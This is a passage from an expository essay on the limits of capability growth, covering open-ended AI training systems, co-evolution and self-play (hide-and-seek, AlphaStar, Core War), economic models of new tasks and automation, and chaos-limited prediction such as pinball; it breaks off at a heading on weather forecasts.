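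They are weaker evidence of new abilities. The agents' language models learned from human writing, which is full of governments and divided labour, so the agents may have recalled these arrangements instead of inventing them. The models also stay fixed during a run. *TerraLingua* notes this about such systems in general and concludes that any growth in complexity has to come from the shared environment. An agent can then use the population's accumulated knowledge only as far as it can find, read and understand it, like the Wikipedia reader whose memory fills up.

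### Running out of tasks or out of computing

The count of new tasks can slow because few remain or because each one takes more computing to learn. In the original POET, courses in the three categories of difficulty took an average of 638, 1,180 and 2,178 rounds to solve, nearly doubling from each category to the next. Three averages with wide margins of error cannot establish a trend, but the way the required computing grows makes a large difference to how many more tasks a system that has solved 1,000 could solve with 100 times as much computing in total.

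| Cost of each new task | Total tasks solved with 100 times the computing |
|---|---|
| Always the same | 100,000 |
| Rises in proportion to the number already solved | about 10,000 |
| Doubles with every task | 1,006 |

A system could have an infinite supply of tasks and still appear to have stopped inventing new ones because it lacks computing. Researchers can test for this by adding more. If the count of new tasks stays flat, the world or the agent has to change, as in the original POET, where further training on the same five kinds of obstacle added almost nothing.

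None of these systems has yet shown growth that is certain to continue. Enhanced POET comes closest, because its count did not flatten during the 12 days the researchers watched it, but they expect it to flatten eventually. AdA did flatten. The trials of OMNI-EPIC, the Darwin Gödel Machine and TerraLingua were too short, or measured the wrong thing, to show whether growth would continue. Improvements so far have come from replacing whichever part limited the system most, and a person has usually done the replacing. Uber's researchers gave POET a better way to draw the ground, and DeepMind's gave XLand hidden rules. A system that made such changes to itself would be a stronger candidate for lasting growth, but it would also need a judge that improved along with it.

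## Opponents who keep improving

POET and XLand needed a program to invent each new task and a filter to throw out the useless ones. An opponent can supply new tasks just by improving, because beating it then takes more skill. This happens in nature through co-evolution, in which two or more populations adapt to each other, and in computers through self-play, in which a program trains against copies or earlier versions of itself.

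### The Red Queen hypothesis

In 1973 the American biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that, within a group of related species, the risk of extinction hardly depends on how long a species has already existed. Solé, in *Revisiting Van Valen's Red Queen Hypothesis*, writes this as an equation. If a group starts with $N_0$ species and has a constant extinction rate $\delta$, the number left after $t$ million years is

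$$N(t)=N_0e^{-\delta t}$$

With an extinction rate of 0.2 per million years, for example, half the species disappear in about 3.5 million years, and half the rest in the next 3.5 million. Mammal species today seem about as likely to die out as their ancestors were 200 million years ago, which is odd if adaptation keeps making species better at surviving.

Van Valen's explanation was that a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which also adapt. If hares become faster, foxes catch fewer of them. The faster foxes then leave more offspring, until the hares are in as much danger as before. He named the idea after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is. A fox that already catches nearly every slow hare has little to gain from more speed, but it has a lot to gain once the hares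 are faster, even though nobody designed the new challenge.

The fossil pattern is weak evidence for this mechanism, because extinction would also be steady if accidents such as changes in climate struck old and new species alike.

### Sorting networks and their parasites

Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, used co-evolution to design sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that puts numbers in order. Each comparison swaps the numbers in two positions if they are out of order. Shorter lists are better. For 16 numbers, Bose and Nelson found a network with 65 comparisons in 1962 and conjectured that none could be shorter. In 1964 others found one with 63, which many people again took to be the best possible. Two more discoveries in 1969 lowered the record to 62 and then 60.

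Hillis first evolved populations of 65,536 sorting networks, scoring each by the share of test lists it sorted correctly. The best network used 65 comparisons. A fairly good network would spread through the population and then stop improving, because it was hard to improve without first getting worse. Most of the tests had also become too easy to show which networks were better.

He then added a second population, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test lists, and it scored a point for every list the network at the same location failed to sort. Easy tests therefore died out. When many networks shared a weakness, tests that exposed it spread, so the networks could not settle on one flawed design. These runs were still changing after tens of thousands of generations, and the best network needed only 61 comparisons.

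That was still one comparison more than the record. The parasites improved the search, but they could not lower the minimum number of comparisons the problem requires. Hillis's encoding also ruled out networks with fewer than 60 comparisons, so his program could at best have equalled the record, however long it ran.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) describes two teams trained to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders gain a point if no seeker can see any of them and lose a point otherwise, while the seekers get the opposite score. The seekers cannot move at first, which gives the hiders time to prepare. The teams learned to use the boxes and ramps, although doing so earned no points directly.

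| Games played so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| At the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the play area |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
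| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. Box riding works because the simulation lets an agent propel itself even when it is off the ground, and a box it is holding moves with it.

The researchers think the agents are unlikely to get past the sixth strategy, because the space of strategies is "inherently bounded". They had already been wrong once about which strategy would be last, but their reason is plausible, since the world contains only a few kinds of object and an agent can do little except move, grab and lock. The hiders had still not found a perfect defence. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box, and the hiders' average score kept falling even after they had learned the sixth strategy.

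Any fixed, finite game, such as chess, has a best possible result, so an improving opponent makes it harder only until that opponent plays perfectly, which may take a very long time. The opponent can lead an agent to difficulties the game already contains, but it cannot add new ones. Players can therefore keep improving without end only if the game keeps growing.

### Going round in circles

A contest can also go on forever without anyone getting better. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) uses rock-paper-scissors to show how this happens in self-play. An agent that plays rock loses to a new version that plays paper. The next version switches to scissors, and the one after that goes back to rock.

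Each version always beats the one before it, so a record of the latest games would look like endless progress. But against a fixed panel of one rock player, one paper player and one scissors player, every version wins once, draws once and loses once. Researchers can therefore detect real progress by testing new agents against saved old opponents, as Lenski's group does with frozen bacteria.

One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which each new version trains against a mixture of all the earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, the mixture approaches the equilibrium of playing each move one third of the time.

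In more complex games, skill matters as well as style. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the strategies in games people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of strategies at that level that beat each other in cycles. The worst strategies, which try to lose, form the narrow point at the bottom. The middle is wide because players of average skill can win in many ways, each with its own weaknesses. Near the highest skill levels, strategies vary less and results depend mostly on skill.

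Some games provably contain enormous circles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, two players use their early moves as a code that identifies their strategies, then deliberately win or lose according to a prearranged table, which can contain any circle. In tic-tac-toe, this method can produce any pattern of wins, draws and losses among 47 strategies, and in Go it gives a circle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Nobody would play this way to win, so the proof shows that large circles exist at middling skill levels, but not that they shrink near the top.

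Czarnecki and colleagues found evidence for a narrow top in experiments. For most of the games, they created about 1,000 players by running standard search programs with different settings, including some that tried to lose. They had these players play each other, removed the group that makes up the equilibrium, and repeated the process with the rest. In nine real games, including Connect Four and tic-tac-toe, the groups were largest at medium skill and small near the top.

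Other games have a different shape. In Blotto, players secretly divide their soldiers among several battlefields, and they must mix more and more strategies to play better. In the Disc game, an invented contest in which strategies beat one another in a cycle, agents kept cycling however many opponents they trained against. In the real games, agents also cycled when the training population was too small, but almost every population above a certain size reached the best strategy. If the population includes all the rival styles at one level, only a strategy from a higher level can beat all of them.

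If this picture is right, competition between improving opponents becomes less varied near the ceiling, because fewer distinct styles remain to be beaten. But a program can be far better than people in ordinary play without being near the ceiling, as KataGo's losses to the ring trap showed. The sampled players also came from a few kinds of search program, so the sample could have missed unusual strategies like the ring trap.

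### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players build armies in real time and see only part of the map. Unit types counter each other, much as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents, so it trained its program, AlphaStar, against a league of opponents with different aims. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe the league in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

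AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players, which put it above 84% of them. The league then trained three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, to beat everyone. They played most often against the past and present opponents that gave them the most trouble. Three "main exploiters" played only against the current main agents to look for their weaknesses, and six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. An exploiter did not have to be a good all-round player, and the system regularly reset the exploiters so they would look for different tricks. Training took 44 days and produced almost 900 distinct players.

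In a smaller experiment, plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, and a mixture of self-play and games against past opponents that were hard to beat reached 1,540. A gap that size means the higher-rated agent would win only about 53% of their games. But against its hardest earlier version, the self-play agent won 46% of games on average, while the other agent won 71%. The self-play agent had forgotten how to beat some of its past versions, which its rating barely reflected. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824.

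There are good signs that the full league did not cycle through the same strategies. The equilibrium among all its players consisted mostly of recent ones, and the main exploiters became less successful over time. The main agents also did better against a separate set of opponents that followed human strategies, which matters more because those opponents were not used in training.

AlphaStar's final agents were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. The ratings came from anonymous online games, so they do not measure how AlphaStar would fare against someone who could study it over many matches. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

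### Programs fighting in Core War

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar race between computer programs in Core War, a game from 1984. The programs, called warriors, share a circular memory of typically 8,000 cells and take turns carrying out one instruction each. A warrior can overwrite any cell and wins by making its opponents crash. Some scatter crash instructions through the memory, while others copy themselves or search for the enemy before attacking.

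In each round of the experiment, a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, changes the code of existing warriors to find one that does well in a battle with all the previous rounds' winners. The system sorts candidates by how much memory they use and how many processes they run at once, and keeps the best of each type. This preserves unusual designs that may lead to better ones. The search did worse when the researchers kept only the best warrior overall.

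Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3% of the human ones, but the average evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9%. Most had specialized in beating one opponent.

They then ran many rounds from each of 96 starting warriors. To measure progress, they defined a warrior's generality as the share of 317 human-written warriors, none of them its training opponents, that it beat or tied one-on-one. Average generality rose over the rounds, and one of the best warriors beat about 80% of the 317 outright. Training against the previous ten winners instead of only the latest one cut the number of rock-paper-scissors circles by 77%.

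The runs converged weakly. Warriors from different runs came to perform more alike against the panel, while their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to mammals and insects evolving eyes separately. The trend is visible only across many runs and is so slow that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

Warriors also changed less from round to round within each run. This is partly due to the design, because when a warrior faces ten earlier winners, the newest is only a tenth of the opposition. The design cannot easily explain why separate runs became more alike. That result fits the spinning-top picture, in which better players have fewer styles to choose from.

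Kumar and colleagues consider Core War rich enough in principle for an open-ended arms race, because its language can express any computation. These runs were too short to test that. Generality also cannot exceed 100%, so a warrior that beat the whole panel could keep improving without the measure changing.

### Relative and absolute gains

In a zero-sum contest such as hide-and-seek, the two teams' points add up to zero whether they chase each other clumsily or build shelters. If two equally rated players each gain 500 rating points, each still wins half of their games, but if only one gains them, that player wins about 95%. Greater ability can therefore greatly benefit an individual without raising the combined score.

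The total can even fall if improvement uses up resources. *The Red Queen Principle* (Heylighen, 1993) gives the example of a forest in which each tree grows taller to escape its neighbours' shade. The trees end up taller, but on average they collect the same amount of sunlight as before and put more resources into their height.

Some contests also produce absolute gains. Hillis's parasites scored only when a sorting network failed, but the contest produced a shorter sorting network that is useful outside it. The gains in hide-and-seek were smaller. Baker and colleagues gave the trained agents five new tasks, such as finding the way back to a starting point. On three of them, the agents learned faster and finished better than two comparison groups, but the differences were modest.

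### Financial markets

Traders compete over information. A trader who learns before others that a company is doing well can buy its shares cheaply, at the expense of whoever sells them. All traders together own the whole market, so their average return before costs is the market's return, and one trader can beat it only if another falls short.

Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that even clever traders cannot use up every such opportunity if information is costly. If prices already reflected everything that anyone could find out, nobody would earn anything by doing research, so people would stop doing it and prices would no longer reflect the information. In equilibrium, prices reflect only part of what informed traders know, which Grossman and Stiglitz call "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

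Suppose research costs each trader $1 million a year, and informed traders together gain $10 million a year from people who know less. Ten traders can cover their costs, but an eleventh would make the research unprofitable for all. If one trader then finds an AI system that does the same research for $100,000, that trader earns an extra $900,000 a year. Once everyone has the system, up to 100 traders can cover their costs, and the extra profit disappears. In practice fewer could do so, because prices reveal more of the information as more traders act on it, which leaves less to gain.

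So some edge always remains, but it may only be large enough to cover the cost of finding it. The argument does not show that a much more intelligent trader could keep earning large profits, especially if its rivals have similar systems. The same applies to AI systems that bet on prediction markets. Better research does bring an absolute gain, because more accurate prices help people decide where to invest. Unlike in chess, news keeps arriving from outside the market, so traders never finish learning about it.

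### Evidence for lasting races in nature

Some of the best evidence for continuing Red Queen dynamics comes from parasites and their hosts. Solé cites laboratory experiments with viruses that infect mammalian cells, and studies of the water flea *Daphnia magna* and a bacterium that infects it. The water flea results fit a pattern in which the bacteria adapt to the most common types of flea, so rare types do well until they become common and the bacteria adapt to them too. This race can last indefinitely, but it may cycle through types, as in rock-paper-scissors, without steady improvement.

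The evidence is mixed on whether competition between species drives evolution over millions of years. One study of fossil land mammals strongly supports competition as the driver, while research on other groups finds that both competition and outside events play a part. Anthony Barnosky's rival "Court Jester" model attributes most evolution and extinction to unpredictable changes in the physical environment. Under this model, the Red Queen could still dominate over short periods, with climate and the movement of continents mattering more over long ones.

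Theorists also disagree about how common these races should be. Nils Stenseth and John Maynard Smith showed with a simple model that species can keep evolving in response to each other even if their physical environment never changes. But in *Reining in the Red Queen*, Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013) found that in a three-species game, all three kept adapting in only a very small minority of possible outcomes. They also point out that cooperation between species can make an ecosystem more productive and so increase the resources its members compete for, in which case the contest is no longer zero-sum.

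## New goods and new work in the economy

Traders in a financial market mostly compete over gains that already exist, but in other parts of the economy people keep inventing new goods and kinds of work. In 1900 Orville and Wilbur Wright each told the US census that they were bicycle merchants, and ten years later both gave their occupation as "Inventor, aeroplane". The economy is a task world whose tasks change, and how much headroom it leaves for a more capable agent depends partly on how new the added tasks are and how hard it becomes to find more.

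### Job titles since 1940

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) measured how much American work is new. They used the US Census Bureau's index of about 35,000 job titles, which coders use to classify the answers people write on census forms. When coders keep finding a title that fits none of the existing ones, their managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions up to 2018 and identified the titles added, such as "Airplane designer" and "Tattooer" in 1950, "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "Sommelier" in 2010. They excluded rewordings of existing titles, partly by hand. For example, "Software applications developer" did not count because "Software developer" was already in the index.

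"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimates that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked under job titles the Census Bureau had added since 1940. The share was 74% for professionals and 46% for production workers. These figures are rough because the Bureau does not record how many people hold each title. If 60 of an occupation's 100 titles are new and it employs a million people, 600,000 of them are counted as doing new work. This may be too many, since the original census answers from 1940 show that the number of people in new titles rose less than one for one with the share of new titles. But the Bureau seldom deletes titles that have died out, which makes the share of new ones look smaller.

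To find out where new job titles come from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces, like a 1999 method for strengthening fingernails, and as automation if it resembled the occupation's tasks, like a 1979 wash-and-wear coat that reduced laundry work. Augmentation patents led to new titles and more employment, while automation patents reduced employment and brought no new titles. New titles also depended on demand, and appeared more slowly in occupations affected by competition from Chinese imports.

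### Automation against new tasks

*The Race Between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) models the balance between inventions that automate existing tasks and inventions that create new ones. For example, production might take 100 tasks, numbered from the simplest to the most complex, with machines doing tasks 1 to 50. If firms automate ten more, people are left with 40. If inventors then create tasks 101 to 110, in which people have the advantage, and these replace tasks 1 to 10, people have 50 tasks again. In this model, new tasks can keep arriving forever even though the total number of tasks never grows.

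The balance between automation and new tasks can correct itself. Automation raises productivity more than wages, so labour becomes cheaper relative to what it produces. Firms then gain less from replacing workers and more from inventing tasks that employ them. But Acemoglu and Restrepo say there is no guarantee that this balancing force is strong enough. If capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, machines end up doing every task.

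The model also depends on people being better than machines at new tasks. A machine that learned new tasks as quickly as people do would remove that advantage, though new tasks could still appear for machines to do.

### Combining ideas

New goods often combine old ones. Gutenberg's printing press, for instance, brought together movable type, paper, ink and a wine press. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built a theory of economic growth on such combinations, in which each successful one becomes an ingredient for others. With $n$ ideas there are $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs. An essay on theories of innovation, *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, gives an example that starts with 100 ideas and supposes that 1% of pairs lead to something useful. Rounding down at each step gives these numbers:

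| Round | Ideas at the start | Untried pairs | Useful new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

If testing a pair costs $1 million, the entire US output of 2020, $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests a year. Round 6 would take less than a tenth of a year's output, but round 7 would take more than seven years of it. From then on, the testing budget limits how many ideas get tested, because there are more possible ideas than anyone can afford to try. Weitzman concluded that the main limit on growth is people's ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones.

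The result depends on the 1%. Growth can stop if ideas become harder to combine as they get more complicated, and it can explode if they become easier to combine.

Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, replaces the division into useful and useless ideas with a score. Each recipe has a productivity drawn at random, and the economy uses only the best recipe found so far. With $N$ ingredients, each either in or out, there are $2^N$ possible recipes. If the scores follow a bell curve, excellent recipes are extremely rare. Once the best one is 5 standard deviations above average, only about one new recipe in 3.5 million beats it. But the number of recipes also grows extremely fast:

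| Ingredients | Possible recipes | Best recipe, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | 4.9 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 7.1 |
| 80 | about $10^{24}$ | 10.3 |
| 160 | about $10^{48}$ | 14.7 |

Doubling the number of ingredients multiplies the best score by about 1.4. So if researchers double the number at regular intervals, productivity grows at a steady percentage rate. If they instead add the same number of ingredients every year, productivity still rises without limit, but more and more slowly.

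Other distributions give different results. With a lognormal distribution, where very high scores are more common, growth accelerates without limit. With a Gompertz distribution, where they are rarer, productivity rises by equal amounts instead of equal percentages. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of the 1,024 recipes from ten ingredients scores about 0.999 on average, so further recipes can add almost nothing.

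We cannot tell from the odds of success which of these cases applies. Charles Jones proves that after many recipes, $K$ of them, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about $1/K$, whatever the distribution. An inventor who has tried a million recipes has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of setting a new record, whether the ceiling is just above the current best or there is no ceiling. The cases differ in how much each new record improves on the last.

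Nobody can test all these recipes. Just 266 ingredients make about $10^{80}$ recipes, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. As the essay points out, progress in Jones's model would slow down if researchers had to test every recipe at some cost, so the model needs researchers who can skip most of the bad ones without trying them. The mathematician Henri Poincaré similarly said of his own work that useless combinations never even came to mind. A million times more computing would cover only about 20 more ingredients, so better judgement about what to skip, like pruning in chess, could help far more. The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl think AI can help with this search but argue that, in the long run, the number of combinations will outgrow any searcher's capacity.

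Patent data suggest that combining old ideas has remained productive. Charles Jones cites research finding that half of US patents in the 1800s combined older technologies in a new way, and that over three quarters have done so in recent decades. But Teng, an economist at Yale, asks whether recombination sustains progress or crowds out fundamentally new ideas. If it crowds them out, the stock of ideas available to combine would grow more slowly.

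### More researchers for the same progress

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the product of the number of researchers and their average productivity. They found that research effort is rising substantially while research productivity falls sharply, across a range of industries, products and firms. For example, keeping the density of computer chips doubling at the pace of Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

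This is a diminishing return rather than a ceiling, because chip density kept doubling. Suppose each doubling of a technology's performance takes twice as much research as the one before. Ten doublings then take 1,023 units of research, and twenty take about a million, which is far more but still possible. If the technology had a ceiling at ten doublings, no amount of research would produce an eleventh. Someone who kept research effort constant might not be able to tell the two cases apart, since progress would become very slow in both. Increasing the effort is a better test, as with the training systems that invent tasks.

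Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark. The twenty-first doubling of a chip's density adds about a million times as many components as the first. If 18 times as many researchers achieve it, each of them adds about 58,000 times as many components, even though each contributes a smaller percentage increase. Which measure matters depends on what the extra components are worth.

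In Charles Jones's model, steady growth in income ultimately requires a growing number of researchers. AI systems that did research could keep that number growing even if the human population stopped increasing, as long as new copies kept being added. But even if discovery sped up in some fields, slower progress in others would still hold back the economy.

### When half the economy is slow

A bottleneck is a slow part of a process that limits the whole. How tightly it does so depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily people replace one thing with another. With $\sigma=0.5$, if one thing becomes 1% dearer relative to another, people cut the amount they use of it, relative to the other, by only 0.5%. If the economy has two equal halves that produce $a$ and $b$, its total output is then

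$$Y=\frac{1}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1a+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1b}$$

Suppose both halves start at 1 and only the first one improves.

| Output of the first half | Output of the second half | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 |
| Infinite | 1 | 2 |

Infinite productivity in half of the economy only doubles total output. The improving half also becomes so cheap that when it produces 100 times as much, its share of the value of total output falls from 50% to about 1%.

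The example assumes workers stay where they are. If the first half no longer needs its workers and they all move to the second, the second half's output doubles and the limit becomes 4. That matches the limit in the 2025 model *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, which also lets spending move to the slow tasks.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, derive a general formula. If machines can do a share $\Phi$ of all tasks and there is no limit to the number of machines, output per worker approaches $(1-\Phi)^{1/(\sigma-1)}$ times its level without automation.

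| Share of tasks machines can do | Limit if $\sigma=0.2$ | Limit if $\sigma=0.5$ | Limit if $\sigma=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 times | 4 times | 32 times |
| 90% | 18 times | 100 times | 100,000 times |
| 99% | 316 times | 10,000 times | 10 billion times |

If $\sigma$ is 1 or more, output has no cap. The table makes confident claims about bottlenecks hard to defend in either direction. A few remaining tasks can hold back an otherwise automated economy, but the cap may be thousands of times higher than today's output, and nobody can measure $\sigma$ for an almost fully automated economy.

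### Whether the hard tasks ever run out

Korinek and Suh divide all work into tiny tasks, such as recalling a fact or reading a facial expression, and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computing gets cheaper, machines can do more complex tasks. Whether there is a most complex task is disputed, and *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (Korinek, 2023) traces the disagreement to deep uncertainty about the nature of intelligence and the capabilities of the human brain. If the brain's abilities are effectively unlimited, people can keep moving to harder tasks, but if those abilities have an upper bound, machines will eventually reach it.

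Korinek and Suh simulated both possibilities and a mixture of them.

| Range of task complexity | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| No maximum, with machines taking over a steady share of the remaining tasks each year | Grows at about the pace of the past century | Rise forever |
| A maximum, which machines reach in 5 or 20 years | Grows about ten times as fast | Collapse as full automation approaches |
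| A burst of automation, with a long tail of harder tasks left over | Keeps growing | Collapse, then recover and rise with output |

Even without a maximum, wages eventually collapse if too few hard tasks remain. Korinek and Suh illustrate this with an economy in which machines are ten times as plentiful as workers and $\sigma$ is 0.2. As machines take over tasks, wages at first rise, because people specialise in the scarce tasks that only they can do. By the model's formulas, wages peak at about 6.8 times their starting level when machines can do 82% of tasks. At 91% they are back where they began, because so many workers are competing for so few tasks. Between those two points, total output rises from about 8 to 11 times its starting level.

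An endless supply of hard tasks holds output back. As long as some tasks need people, the formula above caps output per worker at any given time. With $\sigma=0.5$, if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1% a year, the cap rises by about 2% a year, however many machines there are. Once machines can do every task, the cap disappears, and output grows as long as people keep investing in more machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, a limit on the complexity of human work therefore ends the headroom for wages but not for output.

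A machine that had mastered every human task would still have headroom for intelligence, since some tasks are more complex than any a person can do. It might go on to those tasks, which Korinek and Suh's model leaves out. But they do consider machines that take over innovation, and they find that enough automation of research could make output grow explosively.

### Wants, relabelled jobs and finite matter

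An economy can have unlimited new goods and still have little headroom if people stop wanting more. Equitable Growth notes that innovations now add less to people's wellbeing because they are so much richer. Economists commonly assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so an extra $10,000 adds about seven times as much wellbeing for someone earning $10,000 as for someone earning $100,000. But every doubling of income adds the same amount, so wellbeing has no ceiling under this formula, though it could under a different one.

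The history of job titles suggests that people don't generally run out of things to want. Autor and colleagues think many new titles, such as hypnotherapist, conference planner and drama therapist, reflect changing tastes and incomes more than technology. People who had enough food and clothing began to pay for other things. These may not add as much to people's lives as earlier inventions did, and some of the spending only improves one person's position relative to another's. Customers may also prefer a person to a better machine, as Korinek and Suh suggest they might with priests and judges, and in those cases extra intelligence brings no gain.

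A related doubt is that many new jobs are old ones under new names. Filtering the census titles removes simple rewordings, but Autor and colleagues agree that new work often applies new expertise to an existing activity, or reflects the growth of a niche such as nail care, and is seldom a fundamentally new human endeavour. Korinek and Suh go further, arguing that at the level of their tiny tasks, innovation never creates anything new and only recombines what people could already do. Writing instructions for an AI system, for example, combines deciding what one wants, drafting, reading the result and judging whether to try again.

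This objection seriously weakens the hope that new jobs will always protect workers, because a machine that could do all the tiny tasks might be able to do any new job built from them as soon as the job appeared. It is a weaker argument about headroom, because a new job can take a long time to learn to do well even if every part of it is familiar. The moves in chess, for example, have not changed for centuries, yet players kept finding better ways to combine them.

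Physical limits are a harder objection to answer. Korinek and Suh find that a fixed resource such as minerals can eventually stop growth and make wages collapse. Growth of 2% a year would multiply output about 400 million times in 1,000 years. If each dollar of output always needed the same amount of energy, energy use would rise just as much. Growth could last that long only if people kept getting more value from each unit of energy and matter. The two-halves example shows how little that helps when nothing can easily replace the scarce resource.

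Better recipes can sometimes loosen this constraint by making something more useful from the same materials. A finite amount of matter allows only a finite number of recipes, so the search for better ones on Earth has a limit in principle. But no one could reach that limit by trying every recipe, because a few hundred ingredients allow more recipes than there are atoms available for testing them.

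## Chaos, randomness and luck

A lack of information about the future limits what an agent can plan, just as a lack of minerals limits what it can make. Some of this information is unavailable to any agent, because tiny measurement errors grow until they make the forecast useless, or because chance decides the result. Both chaos and chance can lower a task's skill ceiling. Luck can also leave the ceiling unchanged and only make it hard to tell who is skilled.

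### The prediction horizon

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If a forecaster's first measurement is wrong by a small amount $\delta$, the error after a time $t$ is roughly $\delta e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the rate of growth. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some size $\Delta$. Setting $\delta e^{\lambda T}=\Delta$ and solving for $T$ gives the prediction horizon:

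$$T=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

To see further ahead by a time $\tau$, the forecaster has to shrink $\delta$ by a factor of $e^{\lambda\tau}$, however long the horizon already is. If errors double every day, each extra day of foresight requires a measurement twice as precise. Ten extra days require about a thousand times the precision, and thirty require about a billion times.

Heninger and Johnson therefore describe the returns to precision as logarithmic, like the returns to computing power in a chess search. But a chess player can see the whole board and lacks only the time to work out what follows, whereas a forecaster of a chaotic system may know the laws exactly, have unlimited computing power and still fail, because reasoning cannot supply digits that nobody measured. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature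 and was uncertain of nothing. Chaos is consistent with his idea, but the intelligence would need perfect measurements, because with nearly perfect ones its predictions would be accurate only for a while.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger analyzed a simplified pinball table for AI Impacts. Three disks of radius $R=2$ cm stand in a triangle with gaps of $L=5$ cm between them. The ball moves without friction and bounces perfectly, and the goal is to keep it among the disks for as long as possible.

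Suppose the ball's path misses the centre of a disk by a distance $b$. It strikes the disk at an angle $\theta$, where $b=R\sin\theta$, and the bounce turns its path by $2\theta$. If the ball starts off course by a tiny distance $db$, the angle changes by $d\theta=db/(R\cos\theta)$. The true path and the predicted path then separate at an angle of $2\,d\theta$, and by the next disk, at least $L$ away, the gap between them is at least

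$$2L\,d\theta=\frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,db\;\ge\;\frac{2L}{R}\,db=5\,db$$

So each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. An error the width of an atom, $10^{-10}$ metres, grows by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, in twelve bounces. That makes it 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit a disk in the middle may miss it altogether. With $\lambda=\ln 5$ per bounce and $\Delta=2$ cm, the formula gives these horizons:

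| Error in the starting position | Prediction horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 bounces |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 bounces |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 bounces |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 bounces |

Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by about 4.3 bounces. Quantum mechanics eventually prevents further gains, because measuring the position more finely than an atom's width makes the velocity less certain, and that error grows too. AI Impacts grants that a superintelligence might predict better than people at eight bounces by designing better cameras and smoother tables, but not beyond twelve. The calculation overstates how far ahead anyone could predict, because it assumes a perfectly known velocity and flawless disks.

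### Control without prediction

Some people are nevertheless much better at pinball than others. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper, hold it, and aim it up a ramp that scores well and brings it back to the flippers. They keep it away from the parts of the table where nobody can predict its path.

Each catch wipes out the error that has built up, so the player has to predict only as far as the next catch, even in a game that lasts hundreds of shots. Similarly, nobody can say which way an upright broom will fall if left alone, but a person can balance one on her palm for minutes. She does this by noticing each wobble and moving her hand to correct it before it grows too large, so quick reactions can matter more than long foresight.

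The horizon therefore limits prediction of the ball, but it limits pinball play only if the player cannot intervene. A task's designer can remove this way around the limit. Some ramps release extra balls after a few uses, and AI Impacts guesses that designers do this to restore the chaos, because a game of perfect catches is dull.

Many chaotic systems also have predictable averages. Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of a simple chaotic system can be predictable even when its path is not, so a forecaster may know how often the ball will hit each disk over a thousand games. They add that this fails when the statistics also drift unpredictably, or when the system settles into different patterns depending on how it starts.

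### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

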